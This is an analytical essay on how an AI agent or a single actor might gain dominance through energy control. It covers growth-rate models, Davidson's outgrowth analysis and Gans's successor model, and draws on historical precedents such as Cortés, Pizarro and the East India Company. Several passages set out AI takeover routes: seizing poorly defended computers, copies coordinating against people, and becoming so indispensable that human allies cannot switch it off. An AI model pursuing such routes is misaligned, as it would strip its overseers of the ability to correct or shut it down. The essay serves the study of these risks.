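Copying a program costs almost nothing, but running the copies takes computers and electricity. If 300 million copies each drew 100 watts, about as much as a human body, they would need 30 gigawatts, the power of nearly 30 sites like New Carlisle. A better program still needs computers to spread, and it gets them if people choose to run it, if it earns enough to rent machines, or if it breaks into them. In the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky described an AI that took over poorly defended computers on the internet and then defended them against other AIs. Without such a defence, easy copying could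 also work against the leader, because customers who switched to the best program this year could switch to a rival's next year.

Copies of one program may not act as one agent either. Suppose two electricity companies rent copies of the same model, one to sell power and the other to buy it. Each company tells its copy to get a better price at the other's expense. Karnofsky's argument assumes that AI systems would coordinate with one another against people, in which case it would not help people that many companies and governments had AI of their own. If the systems did not coordinate, the hundreds of millions of copies could still be working for rivals.

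Copies of an AI could also act together without any of them giving orders. If training gave them all the same goal for the world, they would resemble Bostrom's case of a singleton formed by shared values. If instead they all obeyed the company that made them, the company would hold the power.

### Growing faster than everyone else

One holder of energy could also come to dominate without conflict, by growing faster than the others for long enough. Let r be the ratio of its holdings to everyone else's. If both sides grow steadily,

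r(t) = r(0)e^(dt)

Here t is time in years, e is about 2.718, and d is the difference between the two yearly growth rates, compounded continuously. If an AI agent starts with 1% of the world's electricity supply, r(0) is 1/99. The agent's supply equals the rest of the world's when e^(dt) = 99, after about 4.6/d years.

| Growth advantage (percentage points a year) | Years to reach 50% | Years to reach 99% |
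|---|---|---|
| 2 | 230 | 460 |
| 20 | 23 | 46 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 9.2 |

Starting with less would not delay the agent much. With 0.1% of the supply and a 20-point advantage, it would draw level after about 35 years, compared with 23 if it started with 1%. Keeping the advantage is harder. If the advantage lasted only five years, an agent that started with 1% would end up with 2.7%.

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), the researcher Tom Davidson asks whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage by growth alone. If all countries grow at the same steady rate, their shares never change. But once AI can do all the work, a country can spend its output on more AI and robots, which produce more output, so its growth rate might keep rising. Davidson uses a simple equation for this:

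Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is a country's initial output and k is a constant. The growth rate is k times current output, so a larger economy grows faster. The table starts with economies whose outputs are 60 and 40, with k chosen so that they initially grow by 3% and 2% a year.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
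| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Four months later, the equation gives the larger economy infinite output. That is impossible, so the equation can hold only for a limited time. Davidson says that output would have to double every couple of years for one country to pull away like this, and acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth significantly.

Trade makes it harder for one country to pull away from the rest, because countries that trade grow together. The United States produces about 25% of world output, so the countries that produce the other 75% could form a bloc and outgrow it. To prevent this, a leader would need to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States could get there, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%.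 The comparison is loose, because Britain started from a much smaller share.

The objection that worries Davidson most is that other countries could copy the leader's technology. One graph in OpenAI's announcement of o1, a model that works through problems at length before answering, made similar systems much easier to build. The Chinese company behind DeepSeek-R1 copied American training techniques and improved on them. American AI companies could also earn a lot by telling German factory workers how to build robots, but the robots would be in Germany. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading.

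The United States currently restricts exports of AI chips, but the White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) describes technology exports as a means to global dominance. Exports could make other countries dependent on American suppliers, but they would also give those countries technology to copy.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects far fewer leaks once AI does the research, because no human employee would know the secrets and no human spy could join an all-AI research team. This argument is strong for research methods but weaker for products because, as Davidson points out, a rival that gets hold of a robot can take it apart.

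A single company would have to grow even faster. Davidson imagines one with $1 trillion of machines and buildings and a temporary monopoly on the best AI, while the rest of the world has $400 trillion. If its machines could copy themselves every month, the company would have $512 trillion after nine months. But Davidson estimates that such machines would take about a year to double, at least at first, so the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months. In a later note, Davidson thought faster doubling more plausible for a company whose AI had already greatly improved itself.

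Energy from space could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest would have far more energy than countries limited to what reaches Earth. It isn't clear whether a country with 60% of world economic output could claim more than 60% of the energy in space. Davidson's analysis leaves out war, and rivals might fight to prevent such a claim.

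### An AI that cannot control its successor

An AI that builds a more powerful AI could lose control of it, just as people could. Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that an AI might therefore choose not to build one. The model starts from a "jungle economy", in which the strong take whatever they want from the weak. Each person has a strength s, between 0 and 1, and holds f(s) resources. An AI that starts with no strength can spend c(y) resources to reach strength y, and then take everything that weaker people hold. It chooses y to maximise

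∫₀^y f(s) ds − c(y)

The integral is the amount of resources the AI takes, and c(y) is the amount it uses to become able to take them. If each person always has more resources than the AI would use to overpower them, the AI takes everything.

Suppose, for example, that people hold 100 units of energy in equal shares. If c(y) is 40y², the AI uses 40 units to take all 100. If c(y) is 100y², it uses 25 units to take 50. The stronger half of the population keep their energy because the AI would use more energy taking it than it would gain.

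Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that it can gain strength only by switching on one that specialises in gaining strength. Suppose an AI built to make paperclips switches on such a specialist. The specialist would become stronger than the paperclip AI and take its resources to grow stronger still, leaving nothing for paperclips. A paperclip AI that foresaw this would leave the specialist switched off. It could still safely switch on an AI that only did research, because that AI could not take its resources.

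The conclusion depends on AI being no better than people at making a safe successor. A superintelligent AI might try to give the specialist the goal of handing over what it takes and then stopping. Gans doubts this would work, because the specialist might never be certain that its job was done, and switching itself off would be irreversible. But an AI that could improve itself directly while keeping its original goals would not need a specialist, and it would again take everything whenever doing so was worthwhile. Gans leaves open whether any AI could improve itself in this way.

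In the model, people could still build the specialist themselves, which a government might do if it wanted strength and trusted its engineers. Gans also concludes that an AI without strength would have to get its resources by voluntary trade, so it could not make people worse off. But the bidding example from the economic models shows that people who own no energy can lose most of what they use when AI agents pay more for it, even if every sale is voluntary.

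### Coalitions against a leader

Gans's model of the jungle doesn't allow coalitions. In reality, a leader can be stronger than any one rival but weaker than all of them together. Suppose one power has 30% of the world's energy and seven others have 10% each. If the seven pool their resources, they have more than twice as much as the leader. If the leader's energy supply grew 20 percentage points a year faster than theirs, it would take a little over four years to reach half the total. With a 100-point advantage, it would take about ten months, and the others might not agree to work together in time. Conquerors have often succeeded by turning such rivals against one another.

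Members of a coalition also have reasons to distrust it. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. Any 51 of them could trade only with one another and outgrow the other 49, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might prefer that nobody form the first coalition. Davidson doubts that this concern would stop a group united by a common ideology, or a country whose government could prevent it from splitting.

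Resistance to the leader could be more dangerous than the leader itself. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* points out that several militaries have nuclear weapons, and that the mere expectation of an AI takeover could provoke a first strike. This could happen even if the expectation was wrong.

A coalition that could permanently stop any leader, anywhere, would almost be a singleton itself. Bostrom argues that a singleton created in advance might share resources more fairly than one imposed by the winner of a race.

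### Physical limits

Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* argues that physical limits would slow a leader down. A company can't make more of an advanced product without more of every component. People have to move materials and approve plans, and they work slowly. CERN, the European physics laboratory, spent $20 million and several years just on a plan for its next large collider.

The article considers a 100-gigawatt computing cluster. Van de Graaf (2025), in *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race*, puts data centres at about 1.5% of the world's electricity use, or about 50 of the roughly 3,500 gigawatts generated on average. The cluster would therefore use about twice as much electricity as all of them combined.

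These limits make the bottom row of the growth table hard to believe for power stations, because the leader would have to nearly triple its supply every year relative to everyone else's. They don't rule out the 20-point row, which allows decades for construction. The limits also slow rivals, so they could protect whoever already had the best sites, chips and grid connections. Van de Graaf expects energy, chips and minerals to determine which countries and companies dominate AI. An agent that broke into the software of existing power stations would not have to build any, but it would still depend on people to maintain them.

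*The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (Stiefel and Coggan, 2023) argued that the energy needs of the computer chips then in use were a significant and perhaps insurmountable barrier to any artificial general intelligence. Since then, AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics using existing kinds of chips. Energy limits how many copies of such systems can run, but it has not kept them from becoming very capable.

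Milton Mueller of Georgia Tech doubts the idea of AGI itself, calling it an illusion that "distorts and distracts digital governance" in the subtitle of *Artificial General Intelligence* (*Journal of Cyber Policy*, 2025). An earlier paper, *The Myth of AGI*, traces fears about AGI to three connected fallacies. The growth calculation, however, requires only that one holder of energy keep growing faster than the rest, with or without AGI.

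### How close the leading companies are

No AI company was far ahead of all the others in late 2026. In November the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Neon third on its index of AI models, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Three weeks earlier, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, then available only to selected users, had ranked first. Meta's Muse Wonder was further behind, scoring 44 compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. *AI 2027*, a scenario from 2025, described a leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, a longer lead than these rankings suggest.

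Companies also have stronger unreleased models, so an index of released models could miss a larger lead. The index does not measure control of energy either. Anthropic, which had the top model in November, runs some of its AI in a data centre that SpaceXAI owns. Hanson expected this kind of interdependence to keep any one competitor from getting too far ahead.

A close race could still end quickly if one company's AI began to speed up its own development. If two companies started with equal resources, one would have to double its resources relative to the other's about every three months to hold 90% of their combined total within nine months. Software can improve at that rate, although nobody builds power stations that fast.

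Google DeepMind has given two different accounts of whether recursive self-improvement has started. In October 2026, the company reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. In an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, and that Kavukcuoglu did not say the process could run without people.

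Both accounts could be true. AI might do much of the work while the steps that still need people limit the overall speed, or research might be getting harder as fast as AI makes it easier. The lab might also have changed its mind during those six weeks, and a company competing closely with others has reasons to advertise its progress.

If AI sped up research at all the leading companies equally, none would overtake the others, but a given delay would matter more. If the pace of research doubled, a company six months behind would be missing what used to be a year's progress.

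## Conquests and trading companies: small groups that took control of larger societies

An AI agent might be able to dominate the rest of the world without outgrowing it. In the 16th century, groups of a few hundred Spaniards took control of societies thousands of times their size within a few years.

AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used these conquests in a 2020 essay for the research group AI Impacts to argue that an AI would not need godlike technology to take over. The essay describes Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean. All three started with a tiny fraction of their opponents' resources and fought other Europeans along the way. Their technology was better than their opponents', but not overwhelmingly. Kokotajlo guesses that they also had better strategy and diplomacy because they had more experience of this kind of conquest.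 An AI might gain a similar advantage from software alone, such as better programs for drones, cyberattacks and propaganda.

Miller's 2026 catalogue covers many more cases, pairing each of thirteen ways artificial superintelligence could go wrong with historical precedents. It places the three conquests under the first, a large difference in power, along with the Norman conquest of England, the Bolshevik seizure of power in 1917 and the rise of the East India Company. Miller concludes from Pizarro's success that a newcomer can win by capturing a few key positions, because the rest of society keeps obeying orders from those positions.

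### Cortés in Mexico

Cortés had about 450 men when he reached the coast near present-day Veracruz in April 1519, according to *Timing and the Conquest of Mexico* (Hassig, 2016). He marched inland with about 300 of them and in September met the army of Tlaxcallan, a state that was losing a long war against the Aztecs. After three weeks of fighting, he had lost more than 45 Spaniards and had almost no food. Hassig thinks the Tlaxcaltecs could easily have destroyed his force but saw that it could be useful to them. Spanish guns and crossbows could break an enemy's line, and the far larger Tlaxcaltec army could then attack through the gap.

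Cortés entered Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, on 8 November and seized its ruler, Moteuczoma, six days later. The first resource he took was the authority to give orders, which he exercised through Moteuczoma for the next eight months. Then the Spaniards massacred unarmed Aztecs at a festival, and the city rose against them. By then Cortés had about 1,300 Spaniards, because he had absorbed an expedition sent to arrest him. He lost more than 860 of them when he fled the city in the summer of 1520.

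Smallpox reached the area that October and killed about 40% of the people of central Mexico within a year, including Moteuczoma's successor. It weakened the Aztecs before Cortés came back, but it can't explain how he first captured Moteuczoma, which happened eleven months before the outbreak. Kokotajlo considers its effect fairly small because it also struck Cortés's allies and because the Aztecs still raised a huge army.

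The final assault began in May 1521 with three armies, each of about 200 Spaniards and 20,000 to 25,000 native allies. Spaniards made up no more than 1% of the attackers, and Hassig thinks native leaders probably commanded the large forces. Thirteen small Spanish warships intercepted canoes carrying food and water to the island city. The city fell on 13 August, just under 28 months after Cortés landed.

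*Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* (Kokotajlo) describes takeover as mainly a matter of persuading people to obey, with each victory bringing allies for the next. The growth of Cortés's army in Mexico fits this description. It grew about 200-fold in 21 months, doubling about every three months. No power could have raised that many soldiers from its own population so quickly. But most of these soldiers were allies with their own reasons for fighting.

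In *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), the archaeologist David Carballo argues that the Spanish conquest of Mexico would have been impossible without native allies, above all the Tlaxcaltecs. Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* also rejects the story that a handful of Spaniards quickly brought down an empire. Carballo explains that the allies misjudged the outcome because a victorious city in central Mexico usually taxed the losers and left their politics and religion alone, whereas Spain wanted to rule directly. The Tlaxcaltecs kept some self-government for the rest of the sixteenth century, but they had helped replace one dominant power with a more intrusive one.

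### Pizarro in Peru

Pizarro also began by capturing a ruler. He invited the Inca emperor, Atahualpa, to a meeting at Cajamarca on 16 November 1532 and ambushed him there. *How did 168 Spanish Conquistadores Capture an Empire?* reports that Pizarro had 106 men on foot and 62 on horseback. Atahualpa had brought 6,000 unarmed men, of whom about 2,000 died.

The next resource was precious metal. Atahualpa offered a room full of gold and two of silver for his freedom. As PBS's *The Conquest of the Incas* describes, his messengers announced that the Spaniards could travel freely through the empire to collect it, so Pizarro's men first saw the heart of the country under the emperor's protection.

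The empire had just come through a five-year civil war between Atahualpa and his brother. The magazine Archaeology also attributes Pizarro's success to superior weapons, horses and native allies, but says disease played a large part in Spain's long-term hold on the region. By one estimate, the population fell from about 12 million before the conquest to about 670,000 within a century.

*Sometidos al Cuzco y aliados de España* (Bravo Guerreira, 2003) collects early testimony about two of the allied peoples, the Cañari and the Chachapoya, both of whom the Inca had subjugated. Members of both groups were with the Spaniards in 1536, when Manco Inca, whom Pizarro had installed as a puppet ruler, rebelled and besieged the capital, Cuzco. HistoryNet counts 196 Spaniards and some 500 native allies inside the city, though other estimates of the allies are much higher. There is also physical evidence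 that native people fought on both sides. Science News' *Inca cemetery holds brutal glimpses of Spanish violence* describes skeletons near Lima, possibly of people who died in the same uprising. Some have wounds from Spanish weapons, but others have fractures that probably came from Inca weapons.

Manco's forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake Cuzco. Organised Inca resistance lasted until the Spaniards captured the last Inca refuge in 1572, 40 years after Pizarro seized the emperor in an afternoon.

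### The Portuguese in the Indian Ocean

The Portuguese targeted harbours. Vasco da Gama reached India by sea in 1498, and by 1515 Albuquerque had taken Goa in India, Malacca in Southeast Asia and Hormuz at the mouth of the Persian Gulf. Kokotajlo puts Albuquerque's usual force at about a thousand European soldiers. Albuquerque also had local help, for example from Timoji, a Hindu privateer who encouraged and joined the attack on Goa. *Conquerors* (2016), a review of Roger Crowley's history of the same name, notes that Albuquerque gained his hold on Asian sea trade without help from disease.

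Portugal made Asian merchants buy passes and pay duties at its ports, and it attacked ships that sailed without a pass. This let it collect money from the spice trade without growing the spices or owning most of the ships. Of the three conquests, this is the most like controlling an electricity grid, since whoever controls the lines can charge for their use without owning a power station.

But Portugal's hold was only partial. Macmillan's *A Portuguese Empire of Commerce* points out that Portugal took most of its bases from small and weak states. It got Macao, in China, through bribery and negotiation. Kokotajlo writes that Albuquerque's plan was completed in 1513, but Albuquerque failed that year to capture Aden, at the entrance to the Red Sea, so spices could still reach Egypt and the Mediterranean without passing a Portuguese fort.

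*Empires of the Weak*, a Times Higher Education review of a book by J. C. Sharman, says that European trading rights in Asia and Africa largely depended on the goodwill of powerful states such as the Mughal and Chinese empires. StrategyPage, reviewing the same book, describes most European possessions there before 1800 as small coastal footholds. Sharman's account fits the Portuguese better than it fits the British in India, who ruled large inland territories by 1800.

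### The East India Company in Bengal

The East India Company reached that position through lawful exchange (accumulation), grants of authority (delegation) and force (seizure). Queen Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 to trade with Asia. For most of the next 150 years it mainly bought goods, especially Indian cotton cloth. In 1717 the Mughal emperor exempted its trade in Bengal from customs duties in return for a small yearly payment. In 1750 it had only about 3,000 regular soldiers.

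In June 1757, at Plassey, Robert Clive of the East India Company led about 3,000 men, most of them Indian, against some 50,000 under the nawab (ruler) of Bengal. Clive had made a secret deal with one of the nawab's commanders, Mir Jafar, whose troops stood aside during the battle. The Company made Mir Jafar the new nawab and received about £2.5 million. It won a larger battle at Buxar in 1764, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the *diwani*, the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. The emperor formally delegated this power, but he had just been on the losing side of a war with the Company. In 1772 the Company's own officials took over the administration of the taxes.

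Tax revenue let the Company pay for its own expansion. It had been shipping silver from Britain to pay for cloth, but now it could buy cloth in Bengal with taxes it collected there. It could also hire soldiers to conquer more territory, which it could then tax. Its army grew to about 67,000 men in 1778 and at least 200,000 by the early 1800s, most of them Indian. The Company kept collecting taxes during the famine of 1769–70, which killed millions of people in Bengal.

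Miller treats the Company as a model for AI systems introduced to manage trade or finance that end up governing. The comparison works best if the Company's officials in India stand for the AI agents and its directors in London for the owners. A letter took about six months to arrive, so the officials often started wars and explained them afterwards. Officials could also profit from these wars, as Clive did when he made £234,000 from Plassey. The directors disliked the cost of the wars but kept the territory.

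The British state took control of the Company in stages:

- In 1773, after the Company ran out of money and asked for a loan, Parliament passed an act that gave the government some say over its rule in India.
- In 1784 a second act put its political decisions under a government board.
- In 1813 Parliament ended its monopoly on trade with India, and in 1833 it ended the Company's trading altogether.
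- In 1858, after a rebellion that began among the Company's Indian soldiers, the Crown took over its territory and its army.

Parliament could do this because the Company's directors, shareholders and charter were all in Britain, but it still took 85 years from the first act to the last. The people of Bengal had no such means of controlling the Company, and they did not regain control of Bengal when the Company lost power, because the Crown replaced it. A government that took control of an AI company or its agents could likewise keep their power stations for itself.

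### Allies, food and gunpowder

All these newcomers depended on local people, so they seem poor precedents for an AI acting against all of humanity. Kokotajlo replies that an AI could have human allies too. The conflict might be between people with AI advisers and people without them, and by the time the first group won, its advisers might be the real rulers. That group might believe it was using the AI, as the Tlaxcaltecs believed they were using the Spaniards. A government that relied on AI to defeat a rival might then be unable to run its army or electricity grid without the AI.

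The human allies of an AI could switch it off if they controlled the computers it ran on. The Tlaxcaltecs had a similar option in September 1519, when they could have killed every Spaniard in their territory. They spared them because the Spaniards were useful, and later more Spaniards arrived than the Tlaxcaltecs could have dealt with. An AI's allies would likewise have to switch it off while they still could, which might be while it was winning their war for them.

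Another objection is that conquerors could live off the land, as Cortés's men did when they ate food that their allies grew. But an AI needs chips, power stations and spare parts, so it would harm itself if it wrecked the society that makes them.

Cortés had a similar weakness, because his gunpowder came by sea. Ships rarely risked the Gulf of Mexico in the hurricane season, so he could expect no new supplies from about July until the end of the year. During the siege he ran so short that he had a catapult built, but it failed. Cortés's allies apparently knew nothing about the shortage. Hassig thinks the Aztecs would almost certainly have turned the war in their favor if they had held out for a few more weeks. Opponents could defeat an AI by cutting off its chips or electricity, but only if they knew what it was short of and could hold out long enough.

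The need for industry is a stronger objection to a violent takeover than to a quiet one. The East India Company took over Bengal's tax system rather than destroying it, and paid Indians to work for it. An AI agent with enough money could pay engineers to maintain its power stations in the same way. This makes the Company a better precedent than Cortés for control of energy, at least until machines can do the maintenance.

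Surprise also helped the conquerors. The Spanish captured Atahualpa in much the same way as they had captured Moteuczoma 13 years earlier, and Atahualpa had apparently never heard of him. People today have had plenty of warning about AI, but the warning is not much use if they can't tell which system to distrust.

### Conquerors who failed

Famous conquests are a biased sample, because people remember the expeditions that won. Several similar ones failed:

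| Expedition | Opponent | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Pánfilo de Narváez lands in Florida with about 400 men, 1528 | Local peoples, including the Apalachee | Four men reach Mexico City in 1536 |
| Hernando de Soto invades what is now the southeastern United States with more than 600 men, 1539 | Many separate chiefdoms | De Soto dies in 1542, and about half the men get out alive |
| Portuguese ships fight off the coast of southern China, 1521–22 | Ming China | Chinese fleets drive them away |
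| The East India Company goes to war over trading rights in India, 1686 | The Mughal Empire | The Company asks for pardon and pays a fine in 1690 |

The first two are especially informative because both leaders had taken part in the famous conquests. Narváez commanded the expedition sent to arrest Cortés, and de Soto, one of Pizarro's captains, carried Pizarro's invitation to Atahualpa. They took horses, steel and guns to North America, but found no emperor whose capture would make millions of people obey. Central control had made Mexico and Peru easier to take over. Similarly, a power grid run from a single control room might be easier for an AI agent to take over than one run by many separate operators.

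The other two failures show how much depended on the opponent. The Portuguese failed against Ming China, which had large fleets and soon copied their cannon. The East India Company lost to the Mughal Empire when the empire was near the height of its power. The Company won 70 years later, when it had better soldiers but the empire was also much weaker and breaking up.

Kokotajlo denies having cherry-picked the three conquests. He argues that the Aztec and Inca empires were the largest in the Americas, and that there was no other region like the Indian Ocean where the Portuguese could have failed. He had also predicted a third case from the same period, based only on Cortés and Pizarro, and then found Albuquerque. That is some evidence of a pattern, but a search for successful conquerors leaves out those who failed. The cases are also not independent, since Pizarro probably learned from Cortés.

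Even the success rate in the Americas depends on what counts as an attempt. Asked about failures, Kokotajlo guessed that between 6 and 12 expeditions had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. If so, Cortés and Pizarro were two successes in 8 to 14 attempts, a rate of 14% to 25%. But the rate could be as high as two out of two if we count only expeditions that reached a great empire. Adding Portugal's defeats in China would lower it.

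None of these figures is a probability that an AI would succeed. Estimating that would require knowing whether AI agents will resemble Cortés, who succeeded in Mexico, or de Soto, who failed in North America, and we can't learn that from history. But even one successful conquest is enough to refute the claim that a newcomer must be stronger than everyone else combined to take control.

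## Energy transitions: who gained and lost control when the source of energy changed

New sources of energy have also shifted control from one group to another, usually more slowly than conquest did and sometimes without fighting. In the largest such shift, people took energy away from other species.

### People and other species

Nearly all life on land depends on what plants grow with the energy of sunlight. Ecologists estimate how much of this growth people appropriate by adding what people harvest or burn to the growth lost because farms and towns have replaced wild vegetation. *Global human appropriation of net primary production doubled in the 20th century* (Krausmann, Erb and colleagues, 2013) found that people's share of potential plant growth rose from 13% in 1910 to 25% in 2005. The population grew almost fourfold over that period, but the share only doubled, mainly because crop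 yields rose.

Other estimates differ. *A global land-use data cube 1992–2020* (Matej, Weidinger and colleagues, 2025) puts the share at 19% in 2020, and at 68% on cropland alone. *Planetary Health Check 2025* (Arcadia Foundation, 2025) puts it at 30%. These estimates use different methods, so they aren't evidence that the share fell after 2005 or rose again after 2020.

The change is clearer among mammals. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon et al., 2025) estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as people and their domesticated mammals together. People and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. The Weizmann Institute puts wild mammals at 60 million tonnes, which is 5% of the total.

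Wild mammals declined even though the total weight of mammals almost tripled. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) attributes the increase to fossil fuels, synthetic fertiliser, more productive crops and cleared land. In the bidding example from the economic models, a larger supply of energy protected people because they still had money to buy some of it. Wild animals could not buy any of the new energy, and people cleared their habitat to produce it.

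Cattle make up 38% of all mammal biomass, far more than wild mammals and slightly more than people, and they eat an enormous amount of plant energy. But people decide what cattle eat and when they die. A population can therefore receive a large share of a society's energy without controlling any of it.

Growiec compares humanity's escape from natural selection with AI's possible escape from human control. Evolution produced many species that pursued survival and resources as well as they could. About 70,000 years ago, people began to build up knowledge over generations, which let them change the world far faster than natural selection could change them. Growiec describes humanity as "a first instance of advanced intelligence with misaligned goals". AI might outpace people in the same way, because it could act and improve much faster than they could respond.

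The comparison is strongest on speed. It is weaker on control because AI developers, unlike natural selection, have intentions that a system could defy, and they can test the system, retrain it or switch it off. Wild animals are a closer parallel for people who had lost control of AI, but animals never designed their rivals or owned the machines their rivals ran on.

### Energy per person

The historian Morris (2022), in *Prosperity in the Very Long Run*, argues that people have been finding ways to capture more energy for at least 45,000 years. Morris's estimates for the most developed Western region of each period count food, fuel and the energy in everything people make:

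| Date | Main way of life | Kilocalories per person per day | Equivalent in human bodies at 100 watts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14,000 BCE | Foraging | 4,000 | 2 |
| 5000 BCE | Early farming | 8,000 | 4 |
| 1 CE | Farming, Roman Empire | 31,000 | 15 |
| 1800 | Farming and early industry | 38,000 | 18 |
| 1900 | Industry | 92,000 | 45 |
| 2000 | Industry, United States | 230,000 | 111 |

Morris started from six estimates that the geoscientist Earl Cook published in 1971 without giving sources. For recent centuries, Morris combined fuel statistics with population figures. For ancient societies, the evidence includes excavated houses and how much wheat a day's wage could buy.

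Many scholars reject Morris's figures for the period before 1800. The economic historian Gregory Clark holds that the average person in 1800 was no better off than the average person 100,000 years earlier. According to Morris, David Graeber and David Wengrow dismissed attempts to measure ancient incomes as "a bit silly". Malanima (2013), in *Energy Consumption in the Roman World*, finds that energy use per person was the same in all agrarian societies from the fifth millennium BCE to the 19th century, whereas Morris's figures rise almost fivefold. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, since Malanima counts food, firewood and fodder. The dispute doesn't affect the jump after 1800, for which the evidence is much better.

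The average energy captured per person does not show who decides how a society uses that energy. *Fueling Value Change* (Ranalli, 2016) summarises Morris's view that people became more tolerant of hierarchy when they took up farming and less tolerant of it when they began to burn fossil fuels. Energy capture per person rose both times, so it did not reliably bring more equality.

Morris explains the difference by what each way of life required, an argument Pitetti (2017) quotes in *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* as "each age gets the thought it needs". If that is right, modern support for equality may depend on an economy that needs most people's work, and that support could weaken if machines did the work instead. This would be a cultural route to gradual disempowerment. But people have also defended equality when doing so put them at a disadvantage, so the explanation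 is probably incomplete.

### British landowners and coal

Before coal, landowners controlled most of the energy supply, because fields fed the people and animals that did the work and woods supplied the fuel. Coal supplied about half the energy used in England and Wales by 1700 and more than 90% by the 1850s (E. A. Wrigley, *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution*, 2010).

Landowners nevertheless stayed rich and powerful for most of that time. W. D. Rubinstein found in *Men of Property* (1981) that more than half of the wealthiest people in Britain were landowners until about 1880. In the 1870s, roughly 7,000 people owned four-fifths of the land in Britain and Ireland. Landowners also held most seats in the House of Commons until about 1885.

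English law gave landowners nearly all the minerals under their land, including coal, so mining companies had to pay them a royalty on every ton. The state did not take over the coal rights until 1942, when it paid about £66 million for them.

British landowners then lost wealth and power quickly. Coal-fired trains and steamships brought cheap American grain to Britain, and by 1894 wheat cost less than half as much as in the early 1870s. Farm rents fell with it. By then about 60% of men could vote, and governments began to tax large fortunes. The top rate of tax on inherited estates rose from 8% in 1894 to 40% in 1919 and 80% in 1949. In 1911 Parliament took away the House of Lords' power to block a budget.

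In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, Thomas Piketty (2014) estimates that Britain's farmland was worth at least four years of national income around 1700, but less than a tenth of one year's income three centuries later. Many landowning families kept their land. In *Who Owns England?*, Guy Shrubsole (2019) estimates that the aristocracy and gentry still own about 30% of England, but owning land no longer lets them run the country.

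Kulveit and colleagues cite the landowners' decline as a warning to anyone who expects people to live off their capital once AI does the work. Much of the wealth in an AI economy might come from kinds of property that hardly exist today, just as industrial fortunes came from factories and railways. People who bought shares in existing companies could miss out on new ones that grew from almost nothing. AI agents that ran companies might also keep some of the gains.

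AI agents could gain a large share of the economy by keeping even a small part of the return on people's capital. Suppose people own everything at first, the economy doubles ten times, and the agents reinvest everything they keep. If they keep 10% of the return on people's capital in each doubling, people end up with about 60% of the economy. If they keep half of the return, people end up with less than 6%. People would still be far richer than before, by a factor of about 600 in the first case and 58 in the second. The danger in this calculation is therefore that people lose power relative to the agents, not that they become poorer, unless the richer agents outbid them for something scarce, such as energy.

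Britain's history only partly supports this argument. Landowners lost control through votes, taxes and foreign competition as well as the growth of new kinds of capital. They lost it to other people, who had reasons to share power more widely that AI agents might not have. The history also shows that owners can keep control for well over a century after their main asset stops supplying most of the energy.

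People might have much less time if AI speeds up economic growth. Ten doublings take about 350 years if an economy grows by 2% a year, but only 26 years if it grows by 30%, the top of the range that Growiec and Prettner discuss.

### Horses and engines

Working horses owned no property that could protect them when engines took over their work. Austria used 15–20% of its farmland and plant harvest to feed working animals before 1950, according to Krausmann and colleagues. Tractors freed that land for other crops or let it return to forest.

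In *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee (2015) note that the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as steam engines spread. Railways replaced horses on long journeys but created more work for them carrying goods to and from stations. Once cars, trucks and tractors could do that work too, the population fell to about 3 million by 1960.

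A technology can make workers more useful while it does part of their job, then make them unnecessary when it does the rest. Rising demand for human work during the early spread of AI would therefore be weak evidence that the demand will last.

The United States now has nearly 7 million horses, mostly because people enjoy riding and keeping them. The horse population recovered without horses becoming economically necessary again, but their numbers and living conditions depend on what their owners want.

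Brynjolfsson and McAfee think people could do better than horses because people can own capital and vote. Horses also couldn't strike for better treatment, even though American cities depended on them in 1900.

### Coal miners and oil workers

The political theorist Timothy Mitchell argues in *Carbon Democracy* (2011) that coal helped working people win the vote, better pay and welfare programmes because it gave them the power to stop an economy. Large numbers of miners dug the coal underground, where managers could not easily supervise them. Trains carried it along a few fixed routes to factories, ports and power stations, so a strike by miners or railway workers could cut off fuel for everyone else.

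Mitchell reports that between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners went on strike about three times as often as workers in other major industries. In 1912, almost a million British miners stopped work for over a month, until Parliament passed a minimum wage law for them.

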